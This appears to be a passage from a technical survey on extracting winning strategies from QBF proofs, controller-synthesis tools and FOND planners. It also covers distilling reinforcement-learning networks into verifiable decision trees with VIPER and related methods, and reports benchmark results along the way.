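Building the lists takes time proportional to the size of the proof, and no list has more lines than the proof has reductions. The method can stop once it has handled the variables of interest, so it does not have to produce functions for the helper variables.

Solvers sometimes take a shortcut called long-distance resolution, which complicates extraction because it produces clauses containing both u and ¬u. *Unified QBF Certification and its Applications*, the extended version of Balabanov and Jiang's work, gives rules for removing these steps before extraction, but removing them can make the proof exponentially longer. In tests on formulas from the 2005 and 2006 QBF solver evaluations, the solver QuBE-cert refuted 74 false formulas, and 47 of its proofs had no such steps. Extraction from all 47 took about 15 seconds.

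The three solvers tested decided 132 true and 106 false formulas between them. Extraction from proofs gave strategies for 63 of the true formulas and 83 of the false ones. sKizzo and squolem, which construct Skolem functions while solving, gave more strategies for the true formulas, 105 between them. For the false formulas, Balabanov and Jiang ran sKizzo on the negations and obtained no strategies. A SAT solver confirmed about 84 per cent of the 161 extracted strategies within a second each, but could not finish checking five in 1,000 seconds.

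It is sometimes easier to prove a formula true by refuting its negation. The refutation also gives a strategy, because the Herbrand functions of the negated formula are the Skolem functions of the original. For 22 true formulas from circuit design, QuBE-cert's direct proofs gave strategies for 17, while refuting the negated formulas gave strategies for all 22. This approach requires a compact way to write the negation, which is possible when the rules are available as a circuit but often not when only the clauses are available.

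### Preprocessing and QRAT proofs

A preprocessor usually simplifies the formula before the solver runs, and many formulas are too hard to solve without this step. One of the most useful simplifications is universal expansion, which removes a ∀ variable by writing out a copy of the formula for each of its values. Nobody knew how to translate this into Q-resolution efficiently, so the solver's proof applied only to the simplified formula, and users had to choose between solving more formulas and getting a strategy.

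The QRAT proof system (quantified resolution asymmetric tautology) avoids the problem by recording changes to the list of clauses. For a true formula, the proof ends when no clauses are left. Adding clauses needs no check here, because it only makes the existential player's task harder, but deleting them does. To delete a clause C, the proof may name an existential literal l in it. The checker takes every other clause that contains ¬l, removes ¬l and any literals whose variables come after l's in the prefix, and joins what remains to the rest of C. A quick mechanical test must show that each resulting clause follows from the clauses still in the list.

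Heule, Seidl and Biere, in *Efficient Extraction of Skolem Functions from QRAT Proofs* (2014), showed how to obtain a strategy from these deletions. The method is easiest to follow by reading the proof backwards. At the end of the proof no clauses are left, so any strategy wins and every function can start as a constant. Each time a clause returns, the function for the variable of l gets a new first instruction: make l true if the variables no further right than l satisfy every clause that contains ¬l, and otherwise keep the previous function. When the condition holds, making l true satisfies the returning clause without falsifying any other. When it doesn't, the previous strategy already satisfies the returning clause.

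For the true stick formula, a proof can delete (u ∨ e) using e and then (¬u ∨ ¬e) using ¬e. Extraction restores the clauses in reverse order, starting with (¬u ∨ ¬e). No clause contains e yet, so the function sets e to false. When (u ∨ e) returns, the only clause containing ¬e is (¬u ∨ ¬e), which is already satisfied when u is false. The function therefore sets e to true when u is false and otherwise leaves it false, which gives e = ¬u. In the swapped formula, u is to the right of e, and the test correctly rejects the first deletion, which would turn a false formula into a true one.

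Heule and colleagues compared tools on 32 true formulas from the 2012 QBF evaluation:

| Tool | Solved | Strategies confirmed | Average certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocessor bloqqer with QRAT | 32 | 32 | 1.9 MB |
| Restricted bloqqer, then the solver DepQBF | 28 | 27 | 1.0 MB |
| sKizzo | 23 | 23 | 109 MB |
| squolem | 16 | 16 | 0.4 MB |
| ebddres | 15 | 7 | 409 MB |
| DepQBF without preprocessing | 2 | 2 | 0.2 MB |

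The restricted bloqqer uses only simplifications that resolution can express. The comparison favours the full version, because the 32 formulas were the ones it could solve. Extraction and checking then succeeded on all 32, which is a more informative result than the comparison. The full version's certificates were larger on average than the restricted version's, mainly because of one simplification that the restricted version lacks. With that simplification turned off, the full version's certificates were smaller, but one formula went unsolved.

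*Solution Validation and Extraction for QBF Preprocessing*, the journal version by Heule, Seidl and Biere, bounds the size of the functions by a multiple of k·p², where p is the number of steps in the proof and k is the length of its longest clause. Storing the functions as circuits is essential because it lets later functions reuse earlier ones. In one family of formulas, writing the last function as separate clauses takes 2^(n+1) clauses, while the shared circuit grows in proportion to n.

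These results concern true formulas. Chew and Clymo showed that strategies cannot be extracted in polynomial time from QRAT proofs that a formula is false, unless PSPACE-hard problems can be solved in polynomial time. Anyone using QRAT should therefore write the game so that the expected winner is the existential player.

### Extraction from expansion proofs

Some solvers work entirely by expansion, writing out copies of the matrix for selected values of the ∀ variables and passing the result to a SAT solver. An ∃ variable needs a separate copy for each combination of values of the ∀ variables to its left, since its value may depend on them. In the swapped stick formula, e comes first, so it has only one copy. Setting u to false leaves (e) and setting it to true leaves (¬e), which contradict each other.

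The universal player can use this contradiction to choose a move. For the first ∀ variable u, the clauses split into a part for u false and a part for u true. Given the moves already made, at least one part cannot be satisfied, and the universal player should give u the value for that part. A circuit that identifies a part that cannot be satisfied is called an interpolant, and standard methods can compute one from a resolution proof. In the stick formula, the part for u false cannot be satisfied when e is false, and the part for u true cannot be satisfied when e is true, so the interpolant again gives u = e.

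Interpolants computed separately for several ∀ variables can contradict each other. *Strategy Extraction by Interpolation* (Slivovsky, 2024) discusses a formula in which the existential player sets a and b, the universal player sets u₁ and u₂, and the existential player then sets one more variable. Separate interpolants give u₁ = b and u₂ = a, and this strategy loses when a and b are both false. Slivovsky's method computes each interpolant given the values already chosen for the earlier ∀ variables. It gives u₁ = b and u₂ = a ∨ ¬u₁, which wins against every choice. For a proof with m clauses and n ∀ variables, the method runs in time at most proportional to m·n. An earlier method, which combines partial strategies at each step of the proof, has the same bound.

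Slivovsky tested three methods on false formulas from the 2020 QBF evaluation that an expansion solver could decide within 15 minutes. Of these 92 formulas, 88 reached the extraction stage:

| Method | Strategies extracted | Strategies verified |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | 87 | 82 |
| Combining partial strategies | 87 | 80 |
| Playing along the proof, built as a circuit | 42 | 41 |

The circuits for playing along the proof were on average about 30 times as large as the interpolation circuits. In the most extreme case, the proof-playing circuit had more than 100 million gates and the interpolation circuit had 160. Extraction is therefore no longer the main obstacle for formulas that this type of solver can decide. Checking the result took a growing share of the time on longer runs, and the SAT solver did not confirm five of the strategies that interpolation produced. The rates are weak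 evidence about formulas that the solver could not decide, and the evaluation formulas come from many applications besides games.

### Why some strategies force long proofs

Efficient extraction implies a lower bound on proof length. Suppose an algorithm turns every proof of length s into a strategy circuit with at most s² gates. If every winning strategy for some formula needs a million gates, each of its proofs must have length at least 1,000. More generally, if the smallest winning strategy grows exponentially across a family of formulas, then so does the shortest proof in any system with polynomial-time extraction. Researchers use this to prove that particular formulas have no short proofs in particular proof systems.

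The parity formulas are the standard example. The existential player chooses n bits x₁ to xₙ, and the universal player then chooses u. The matrix is true only if u differs from the parity of the bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and otherwise 0. Helper variables y₀ to yₙ, set last, calculate the parity one bit at a time. The formula is false, and the universal player's only winning strategy is to set u to the parity. With one bit and no helper variables, this is the swapped stick formula.

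A chain of n − 1 gates, each combining the next bit with the result so far, computes the parity of n bits. Circuits with a fixed number of layers of "and" and "or" gates, however, need exponentially many gates to compute it. Balabanov and Jiang's lists are circuits of this kind, because following the first line whose condition holds takes only a few layers, however long the list is. Their method turns a Q-resolution proof into such a list in linear time, so every Q-resolution proof of the parity formulas must be exponentially long. Expansion proofs of the same formulas are short, and extraction from them gives a small parity circuit. This limit does not apply to interpolants, because they can have as many layers as the proof has steps.

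In practice, a search-based solver may therefore fail on a game with a short, simple winning rule, while an expansion solver succeeds. However, the link between strategy complexity and proof length holds in only one direction. A simple strategy does not guarantee a short proof, because proving that it wins can be hard. In the extreme case, the matrix is contradictory and the universal player wins with any moves, but the shortest resolution proof of the contradiction can still be exponentially long.

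## Taking the strategy from a planner or a controller-synthesis tool

Engineers use game theory to design controllers, programs that must make a system behave correctly whatever happens around it. The controller is one player and its environment is the other. *SAT-Based Strategy Extraction in Reachability Games* (Een, Legg and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of driver software for a network device. The controller's moves are commands to the device, the environment's moves are hardware events such as errors, and the controller wins once the device has sent a packet. The game treats the hardware as an opponent, even though it has no goal, because the driver must work in every case.

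A controller-synthesis tool searches for a winning strategy in this game. Such a strategy is a correct driver if the game describes the device accurately. Games with a goal to reach are called reachability games. Play can return to an earlier position, so they are easier to draw as graphs than as trees.

### Working backwards from the goal

Kalmár's procedure also solves these games. It starts with the set of goal positions. Each round adds the controller positions with at least one move into the set and the environment positions whose moves all lead into it, until no more positions qualify. The final set, called the attractor of the goal, contains exactly the positions from which the controller can force a win. From any position outside it, the controller has no move into the set and the environment always has a move that stays out, so the environment can avoid the goal forever.

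*Linear Time Algorithm for Weak Parity Games* (2008) describes an implementation that uses counters and runs in time proportional to the number of moves in the graph. A counter can record how many of an environment position's moves do not yet lead into the set, and the position joins the set when the count reaches zero.

A position's rank is the round in which it joins, and the goal has rank 0. The controller's strategy is to move to a position of lower rank. It always has such a move, because its position joined on account of that move, and every move by the environment also lowers the rank. The number of moves left is therefore at most the rank. Like Kalmár's strategy, this one depends only on the current position.

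A game with six positions shows the procedure at work:

| Position | Who moves | Possible moves | Rank | Controller's strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | Goal | | 0 | |
| A | Controller | G or X | 1 | Move to G |
| X | Environment | A or G | 2 | |
| B | Controller | X or Y | 3 | Move to X |
| Y | Environment | B or C | None | |
| C | Controller | Y | None | |

The first round adds A, which has a move to G. The second adds X, since both of its moves now lead into the set, and the third adds B. The fourth adds nothing. Y has a move to C, and the only move from C is back to Y, so the environment can keep the game moving between them forever. From B, the controller wins in at most three moves.

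At A, both moves stay inside the winning region. But if the controller always moves to X, the environment can always return to A, so the controller can stay in a winning position forever without winning, as Garrido Merchán's network often did in the queen endgame. To avoid this, a program has to save each position's rank or winning move as well as the final set.

### Abstract game trees

The largest driver model that Een and colleagues tested has 134 true-or-false state variables, which allow 2^134 combinations. No program can list that many states, so solvers represent each set of winning states by a formula or a diagram. This works badly if the set has no compact representation. Extraction can also take a lot of computation, because the program has to choose one move in each state from what may be a very large number of winning moves.

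Some newer solvers look for a small tree of action sequences, called an abstract game tree, instead of computing the winning sets. The tree must be enough for the controller to win within a fixed number of rounds. A SAT solver tests whether the environment can avoid the goal against every branch. If the environment can't, the controller can win using only actions from the tree. This identifies the winner but not which branch to take in each state.

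In Een and colleagues' small example, the controller waits in the first round while the environment chooses 1 or 2. The controller must answer 1 with action *a*, and 2 with *b* followed by *c*. The solver's tree contains two sequences, wait–*a*–wait and wait–*b*–*c*. The tree proves that the controller wins, but it does not link *a* to 1 or *b* to 2.

Een and colleagues recover this link by interpolation, the technique that also extracts strategies from expansion proofs. At each fork in the tree, the method works as follows:

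1. Separate one branch from the others.
2. Write a formula A for the current states in which the environment can hold out against all the other branches, and a formula B for the states in which it can hold out against the separated branch. No state satisfies both, because the whole tree wins.
3. Compute an interpolant from the SAT solver's proof that A and B contradict each other. This is a formula about the state alone that is true wherever A is true and false wherever B is true.
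4. Take the separated branch in the current states that satisfy the interpolant. Repeat with the remaining states and branches.

In the example, A holds only in the state after the environment chooses 1, where *b* and *c* fail. B holds only in the state after the environment chooses 2, where *a* fails. The interpolant includes the first state and excludes the second, so the strategy plays *a* after 1 and *b* after 2.

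A second interpolant approximates the set of possible next states, so the program doesn't have to compute the exact set. The approximation may include extra states, but only ones from which the rest of the tree still wins.

Different parts of the tree can assign different actions to the same state, so the method records how far each assignment is from the bottom of the tree and uses the one with the smallest distance. This distance works like a rank that falls in every round, so the controller reaches the goal within the number of rounds the tree allows.

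The tests used simplified models of four device drivers. These are the results for the largest model of each:

| Driver | State variables | Time to find the winner | Extra time to extract the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDE disk controller | 34 | 228 s | 55 s (24%) |
| SPI flash memory | 134 | 2,194 s | 192 s (9%) |
| Ethernet | 50 | 876 s | 492 s (56%) |
| UART serial port | 39 | 4,032 s | 1,999 s (50%) |

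Some of the extra time was spent converting formulas between two programs' formats. Without this, the overheads in the table fall to 21, 4, 33 and 26 per cent. In every test, extracting the strategy took less time than finding the winner. Een and colleagues did not compare their method with extraction from winning sets on the same problems, so the results do not show which is faster. The method also requires a limit on the number of rounds, so, like a QBF, it can miss a win that takes more rounds.

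### Planning when actions have several outcomes

A planner takes a description of the possible facts, the available actions, an initial state and a goal, and finds a way to reach it. In fully observable nondeterministic (FOND) planning, an action can have several outcomes, and the agent sees which one occurred before acting again. An adversarial game fits this format if each action represents the player's move and its outcomes represent all the opponent's legal replies.

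A strong plan reaches the goal whatever the outcomes of its actions, so it is a winning strategy. A weak plan reaches the goal for at least one sequence of outcomes, so in a game the opponent may have to help. A strong cyclic plan can repeat actions and reaches the goal if the outcomes are fair, meaning that any outcome with infinitely many chances to occur eventually does.

Assuming fairness is reasonable for dice or unreliable machinery, but an opponent has no reason to be fair. In the six-position game, a strong cyclic plan from C is to keep moving to Y until the environment moves to B, and then win from there. An adversary will always return to C instead, so a planner that reports success in strong cyclic mode has not shown that the player can win.

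A single outcome in which an action fails and changes nothing can rule out a strong plan. In *FONDANT*, Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin (2026) tested planners on tireworld, a driving problem in which changing a tyre can fail. Only three of the 15 instances had strong plans, so they removed the failure outcome, which raised the number to 12. None of the 15 instances of zenotravel, an air travel problem, had a strong plan until they removed the outcomes in which nothing happens. These changes let them compare strong planners on more problems, but a strong plan for an altered problem may not be strong for the original.

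### How FONDANT builds a strong plan

FONDANT works backwards from the goal but groups states together. In its input format, actions and goals can require facts to be true but never to be false, so if the agent can win from one state, it can also win from any state where the same facts and others are true. The planner therefore only has to store the smallest sets of facts from which the agent can win.

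The plan is a list of instructions, each with a set of facts, an action and a rank. An instruction applies whenever all its facts are true. The agent carries out the applicable instruction with the lowest rank.

The planner first stores the goal facts as a set with rank 0. To add an instruction for an action, it chooses, for each possible outcome, a stored set of facts that the outcome does not make false. The new set contains the facts the action requires and, for each outcome, the facts in its chosen set that the outcome does not make true. It gets a higher rank than any of the chosen sets. After any outcome, an instruction of lower rank applies, so the number of steps to the goal is at most the starting rank.

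A later, smaller set can make an earlier one unnecessary for describing the winning region. FONDANT still keeps the instruction for the earlier set, because the later instruction has a higher rank. Without the earlier instruction, the rank might no longer be guaranteed to fall, and the agent could loop.

The planner can stop as soon as an instruction applies to the initial state. If it runs out of new sets first, no strong plan exists. It can then produce a best-effort plan, which follows a strong plan wherever one exists and a weak plan where only a weak one exists. No other plan does at least as well against every environment and better against some. In a lost game, such a plan can still win if the opponent makes a mistake.

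Aminof and colleagues compared FONDANT with two leading strong planners, PR2 and FOND-SAT, allowing 30 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory per instance. FONDANT solved all 213 instances that have strong plans, while PR2 solved 204 and FOND-SAT solved 162. FONDANT took at most 12.2 seconds per instance. PR2 was faster on average in six of the eight problem families, where both usually finished within seconds. FONDANT's advantage came from the other two families. In one of them, triangle-tireworld, PR2 ran out of time on the larger instances.

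FONDANT showed that nine further instances have no strong plan, taking at most 3.8 seconds on each. FOND-SAT timed out on all nine. PR2 either timed out or showed only that no strong plan exists within a limit on the width of its search.

Despite these times, strong planning is hard in general. It is EXPTIME-complete, so every method needs exponential time in the worst case. The backward computation takes time proportional to the size of the graph, but the graph can be exponentially larger than the planner's input.

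### Strategies that leave several moves open

A strategy with one move per position offers no alternative if, say, a motor fails and that move becomes impossible. A permissive strategy leaves the player a choice among several moves. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, describe whole sets of winning strategies by templates, which place three kinds of restriction on the player:

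- **Unsafe moves:** the player must never make them.
- **Co-live moves:** the player may make them only finitely often.
- **Live groups:** if play keeps returning to positions where moves in the group are available, the player must keep making moves from the group.

The last two concern games that never end, which suit controllers that run indefinitely. If the controller only has to stay in a safe region, the template needs only a list of unsafe moves and includes every winning strategy. A task that requires progress also needs live groups.

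Suppose the six-position game restarts at B whenever it reaches G, and the controller must keep reaching G. Moving from B to Y is unsafe, and the move from A to G is a live group by itself. The controller can go back and forth between A and X for a while, but not forever.

Templates of this kind can exclude some winning strategies. For instance, a player might first give the opponent a chance to move towards the target and make the direct move only if the opponent refuses. If the opponent always cooperates, the player wins without ever making the direct move, which breaks the live-group rule.

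A program can extract one concrete strategy from the template by deleting the unsafe and co-live moves and then alternating among the remaining moves at each position. This takes time proportional to the number of moves in the graph. It works if the template is conflict-free, which means that after the deletions every position still has at least one move, and every position where a live group has moves keeps at least one of those.

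*Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (Anand, Baier and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to games in which both players move at the same time. In the paper's example, a robot has to enter a green area alone while a second robot moves around the same small grid. Each can go clockwise or anticlockwise. If the first robot's choice is predictable, the second can always block it, so the first must choose at random.

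It then gets in with probability 1, which researchers call almost-sure winning. This is slightly weaker than a winning strategy, because an endless run of unlucky choices is possible, though it has probability zero. Unlike a strong cyclic plan, the player's strategy does not assume that the opponent is fair, because the player supplies the randomness.

In these games, the template gives each position one live set for every action the opponent might choose. The set contains the player's actions that would make progress against that choice. The template is conflict-free if two conditions hold at every position:

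1. At least one of the player's actions is neither unsafe nor co-live.
2. Every live set contains at least one such action.

The extraction removes the unsafe and co-live actions and gives each remaining action a fixed positive probability. The resulting strategy needs no memory. Finding it takes time at most proportional to |V|·|Γ₁|·|Γ₂|, where |V| is the number of positions, |Γ₁| is the number of player actions and |Γ₂| is the number of opponent actions.

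The conditions guarantee that the strategy follows the template, so it wins only if the template is correct. Anand, Baier and colleagues proved that their algorithms produce correct, conflict-free templates for three types of objective: always staying in a set of positions, returning to it infinitely often, and eventually staying in it forever.

Templates for separate objectives can be combined by applying all their restrictions together. If the result is conflict-free, the extracted strategy achieves every objective. Otherwise the method gives no strategy, although one may exist. To measure how often templates conflict, Anand, Baier and colleagues added randomly chosen objectives to four games adapted from a synthesis competition. When the existing objective and one new objective each required the play to keep returning to a set of states for ever, the templates conflicted in up to 36 per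 cent of samples. Adding more objectives caused more conflicts.

In turn-based games, when the 2023 method finds a conflict, it requires the player to eventually avoid the positions involved and recomputes the templates. This can also miss a strategy in principle, but it found the full winning region in all 1,400 benchmark games.

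## Turning a trained network into a decision tree

Solvers, proofs and planners start from a description of the game. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning stores its strategy in thousands or millions of numerical parameters, which nobody can read as rules. But a program can query the network for its move in any position and fit a simpler model to those moves. Researchers call this distillation, and they call the network the teacher and the simpler model the student.

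The student is often a decision tree. Each node compares one feature of the position, such as the height of a ball, with a threshold, and the result determines which node comes next. The leaf at the end of the path gives the move. A person can follow a small tree, and a program can go through every path of a large one. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, chose trees because existing tools can check them much faster than networks. Much of the later work on distilling trained agents into trees builds on their method, VIPER.

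### Why copying the teacher's games fails

Fitting a tree to the positions and moves in the teacher's recorded games works badly because the tree's own moves determine which positions it meets next. After one mistake, it may face positions unlike any in its training examples.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Suppose that the student disagrees with the teacher with probability ε in positions from the teacher's games, and that a game lasts T moves. Let J(π) be the expected total cost of playing strategy π, where each move costs between 0 and 1, and let π* be the teacher. Then

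J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

One factor of T counts the opportunities for a first mistake, and the other counts the later moves that may go wrong because of it. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the student would make 0.1 mistakes per game on average if it always stayed in familiar positions, but the bound allows an extra cost of 10. In some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of T. An adversary can make matters worse by steering the game towards positions that the teacher's games never reached.

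*Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) measured the effect on Atari Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. A version of VIPER that used only the teacher's games had about the same fidelity as standard VIPER but scored −7.6, compared with 21.0. Changing how the tree chooses its tests is another remedy. The paper's own method does this, and it did about as well as standard VIPER using only the teacher's games.

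### Letting the student play

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (short for dataset aggregation). The first student learns from the teacher's games. It then plays its own games, and the teacher labels every position in them with the move it would have made. The next student learns from all the positions labelled so far, and the process repeats. The data therefore come to include positions that the students' own mistakes lead to. The teacher must be able to label any position, which is easy for a trained network but tedious for a human expert.

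The improved bound is J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1), where π̂ is the best student from the N rounds and O(1) is a constant. The term ε_N is the lowest average error that any student of the chosen model type can achieve on the positions collected in all the rounds. The number u is the most that one wrong move can add to the total cost if the teacher plays the rest of the game. If the teacher can recover from any mistake within a few moves, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T.

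But if one mistake can ruin the rest of the game, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can query the teacher during training.

### Weighting the positions

DAgger treats every disagreement with the teacher as equally bad. Bastani and colleagues found that this produced much larger trees than necessary, since the tree spends nodes on copying choices that make no difference. Many teachers also provide Q-values, which show how much each choice matters. Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect from making move a in position s and following the teacher afterwards, and V(s) is the total reward from following the teacher throughout. VIPER gives each position the weight

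w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where the minimum is over all moves a. The weight is the difference between the teacher's move and the worst available move. In Backeman's table for the game of 21 sticks, for example, the weight with seven sticks left is 0.90 − (−0.90) = 1.80. With one stick left there is only one legal move, and the weight is zero.

Suppose a strategy has to cover 100 positions, all won for the player and all within the opponent's reach. In 90 of them every move keeps the win. The other 10 are critical, because only the teacher's move wins. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the Q-values are correct, each harmless position has weight 1 − 1 = 0 and each critical one has weight 1 − (−1) = 2. Tree A disagrees with the teacher in eight harmless positions, and tree B disagrees in one critical position:

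| | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the 90 harmless positions | 8 | 0 |
| Errors in the 10 critical positions | 0 | 1 |
| Fidelity | 92% | 99% |
| Share of the total weight on errors | 0% | 10% |
| Result against the best opponent | Win | Loss |

A program that minimises the weighted error would choose tree A, while one that maximises fidelity would choose tree B, which loses to any opponent who finds the one bad position. This comparison assumes that positions can't recur, so progress needs no separate test.

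Bastani and colleagues construct a more extreme case, a corridor with a reward near each end. The teacher walks left, turns down just before the end and collects a reward of T. A student that always walks left disagrees with the teacher in only one position, but it misses the turn and collects nothing. A student that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere but collects T − α, where α is less than 1.

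One weakness of the weights is that they depend on the worst possible move, so a position with one losing move among ten gets the same weight as a position with one winning move among ten. They also depend on the teacher's Q-values. If these wrongly rate every move in a critical position as safe, the weight is close to zero and the tree will probably neglect that position. Weighting also doesn't help where nearly every position is critical, as in the stick table, where correct Q-values give 13 of the 14 entries the same weight.

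### The VIPER algorithm

The inputs are the game, the teacher and its Q-values, the number of rounds N and the number of games per round M.

1. Start with an empty collection of positions.
2. Make the teacher the current player.
3. Repeat steps 4 to 7 for N rounds.
4. Let the current player play M games, and record every position together with the teacher's move there.
5. Add these records to the collection.
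6. Draw a new sample from the collection, choosing each record with probability proportional to its weight w(s).
7. Fit a decision tree to the sample with CART, a standard tree-fitting algorithm, and make this tree the current player.
8. Return the tree that does best in cross-validation, which compares the trees on data kept apart from the fitting.

Resampling in step 6 has the same effect on average as multiplying each error by its weight, so CART needs no changes. If a network outputs a probability for each move instead of Q-values, VIPER uses the logarithm of that probability. This measures how likely the network is to choose a move, and only indirectly how much worse a mistake would make the outcome.

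Bastani and colleagues prove a performance bound for a more general algorithm, Q-DAgger, which combines DAgger with the same weights:

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + Tε_N + Õ(1).

J is now the negative of the expected total reward, ε_N is the weighted error, and Õ(1) stands for a term that grows at most logarithmically. The factor u has disappeared because the weights already include the cost of a mistake. If the student is accurate in the critical positions, the extra cost is proportional to T, whereas DAgger's bound can be proportional to T² however well the student does there. The bound rests on these assumptions:

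- The game lasts T steps, and fixed probabilities determine what follows each move.
- The error is a convex function of the student's parameters, roughly meaning that it has a single valley and no separate local minima.
- The learning method has a no-regret guarantee, which means that its average error over the rounds approaches that of the best single student.
- The number of rounds is on the order of ℓ²T² log(1/δ), where ℓ is the largest possible weighted error. The bound then holds for at least one of the students with probability at least 1 − δ.

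Decision trees do not meet these conditions, because their error is not convex and no learning method for them has the required guarantee. VIPER refits a tree to the accumulated data in each round, which Bastani and colleagues call a heuristic. The theorem therefore supports the choice of weights but does not apply to the trees VIPER produces.

Even if the theorem did cover them, it would not guarantee a winning strategy. It only compares the student's average reward with the teacher's, and it treats any opponent as part of the game's fixed probabilities. If the opponent plays differently than in training, those probabilities change and the comparison no longer applies.

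### Results on Atari Pong

The teacher for Atari Pong was a deep Q-network, which plays from the images on the screen. The tree instead received numbers extracted from the images, such as the positions and velocities of the ball and the paddle. After 80 rounds of ten games each, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that scored 21.0 on average, the maximum and the same as its teacher. Bastani and colleagues also looked for the smallest tree with which each method could reach a given score:

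| Score | VIPER | DAgger, without weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

At the maximum score, weighting made the tree about ten times smaller. A tree with 769 nodes still has 384 tests and 385 leaves, which is easy for a program to examine but too much for most people to take in. Size is a bigger problem in harder control tasks. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, slightly below the network's 4,189.

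The tree earned its perfect Pong score in test games against the game's built-in opponent. Bastani and colleagues could not prove that the tree always wins, because they had no mathematical model of how Atari Pong behaves. They proved a weaker property called robustness, which is how far the numbers describing a position can change before the tree changes its move. A robust move can still be a bad one, so robustness does not show that the tree will win. Computing robustness took less than three seconds for each of five random positions. For a comparable network, the verification tool Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the positions and ran out of time after an hour on the fifth.

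### Proving that a tree never misses the ball

To prove a result about playing strength, Bastani and colleagues wrote a simpler version of Pong with known physics. A ball bounces without friction off the top and sides of the screen, and the player moves a paddle along the bottom. The game ends if the paddle misses the ball. A network learned to survive for 250 steps, the maximum length of a game, and VIPER turned it into a tree with 31 nodes. The tree also survived all 250 steps in every test.

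The proof uses an inductive invariant, a property that recurs throughout play. Whenever the ball is in the upper half of the screen and moving down, it must be moving up again within 40 steps, which means the paddle has returned it. The ball then bounces off the top and the same argument applies, so the player never loses. Forty steps are enough because the screen is 20 units high and the ball moves vertically by more than one unit per step.

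Both the physics and the tree consist of linear rules that apply in different regions, so the whole claim can be written as a formula of linear inequalities. Bastani and colleagues gave the negation of this formula to Z3, a solver for such formulas. If no values satisfy the negation, the claim is true for every starting position the formula covers. Any values that do satisfy it describe a game in which the tree fails.

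Z3 found such a game. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can move back and forth and miss it. The tree's perfect play in tests had not revealed this. Bastani and colleagues examined the failure by hand and found two separate ways to repair it:

- They found a region where the tree made a clearly bad move and added a node at the top of the tree that makes a safer move there.
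- They left the tree as it was and made the paddle one unit longer.

They reran the check for each repair, and Z3 found no further failures. Every check took less than five seconds. Only the added node repairs the strategy. A longer paddle changes the game, which an engineer designing a machine can do but someone playing by fixed rules cannot. People devised these repairs, but a program can also run this loop of checking and repairing.

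The proof covers every permitted starting position and velocity in Toy Pong, but a wall replaces the opponent, so only the player makes choices after the start. A proof for real Pong would also have to cover every return the opponent could make.

The proof also applies only to the repaired tree, not to the original network, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to use the tree to play. Bastani and colleagues report that the network did not have the failure that Z3 found, so the distillation introduced it, but they say they could not know whether the network had other failures.

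Bastani and colleagues' experiments with cart-pole, in which a moving cart must keep a pole upright, show that verification also depends heavily on the property to be proved. A tree with only three nodes achieved a perfect score, and Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that it keeps the pole up for the first ten steps, using a linear approximation of the physics. In a version where the cart should return to rest, both the network and its tree got perfect scores, but neither was stable, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. To get a tree they could prove stable, they had to train it to imitate a controller calculated from the equations of motion instead of the network.

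### Trees for several agents

*MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to games with several agents. Its simpler algorithm, IVIPER, makes a tree for one agent at a time while the others keep playing as their networks do. It weights each position by assuming that the other agents will make their networks' moves. Each tree therefore learns to play with one particular set of partners and opponents.

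MAVIPER grows the trees of a whole team together, one level at a time. While it adds a level to one agent's tree, it predicts what the teammates' finished trees would do, and it drops examples in which too few of them would make the right move. It also changes the weight of a position x for agent i to

w_i(x) = E[Q_i(x, π*_i(x), b) − min Q_i(x, a, b)],

where the minimum is over agent i's actions a, and E is an average over the actions b of the agents outside its team. An average is a poor guide to worst-case play. Suppose an opponent has ten possible actions, and a mistake by the agent costs 2 points against one of them and nothing against the other nine. If all ten count equally, the weight is only 0.2, although a good opponent would choose the dangerous action every time.

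Milani and colleagues tested trees with at most six levels in three simulated environments. In one environment, two defenders must cover two targets while an adversary tries to reach the real one. Only the defenders know which target is real. With IVIPER trees, both defenders focused mostly on the real target, which could reveal it to the adversary. With MAVIPER trees, each defender usually focused on a different target. Replacing a single agent's network with its six-level MAVIPER tree preserved more than 75 per cent of the team's performance in every environment.

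The trees also played against the original networks and against trees made by four methods. When the trees had four levels, IVIPER's defenders succeeded in 33 per cent of games on average and MAVIPER's in about 77 per cent. Milani and colleagues did not search for the opponent that does the most damage to a given tree, and they prove nothing about opponents outside the sample.

### Board-game tactics

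Pong has three possible actions, so each leaf can name one. In chess, each leaf would have to choose among thousands of moves, many of them illegal in a given position. *Extracting tactics learned from self-play in general games* (Soemers, Samothrakis and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by giving the tree a position and one legal move to assess. The tree tests for local patterns around the move, such as a line of pieces that the move would complete. To play, the program assesses every legal move in turn.

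Their teachers were not neural networks but weighted sums of such patterns, which self-play training had produced. A full teacher used between 472 and 852 patterns at most, depending on the game, while a tree with five levels could use no more than 31. Soemers and colleagues compared several kinds of output:

- **Logit trees** give the same kind of score as the teacher, which means little to a person until it is compared with the scores of other moves.
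- **Multiclass trees** estimate whether a move is in the best quarter of the legal moves, the worst quarter or the half between them.
- **Best-action trees** estimate how close a move comes to being the best one available.
- **Imbalanced trees** restrict the best-action tree to a list of rules, so that the first pattern that matches decides the assessment.

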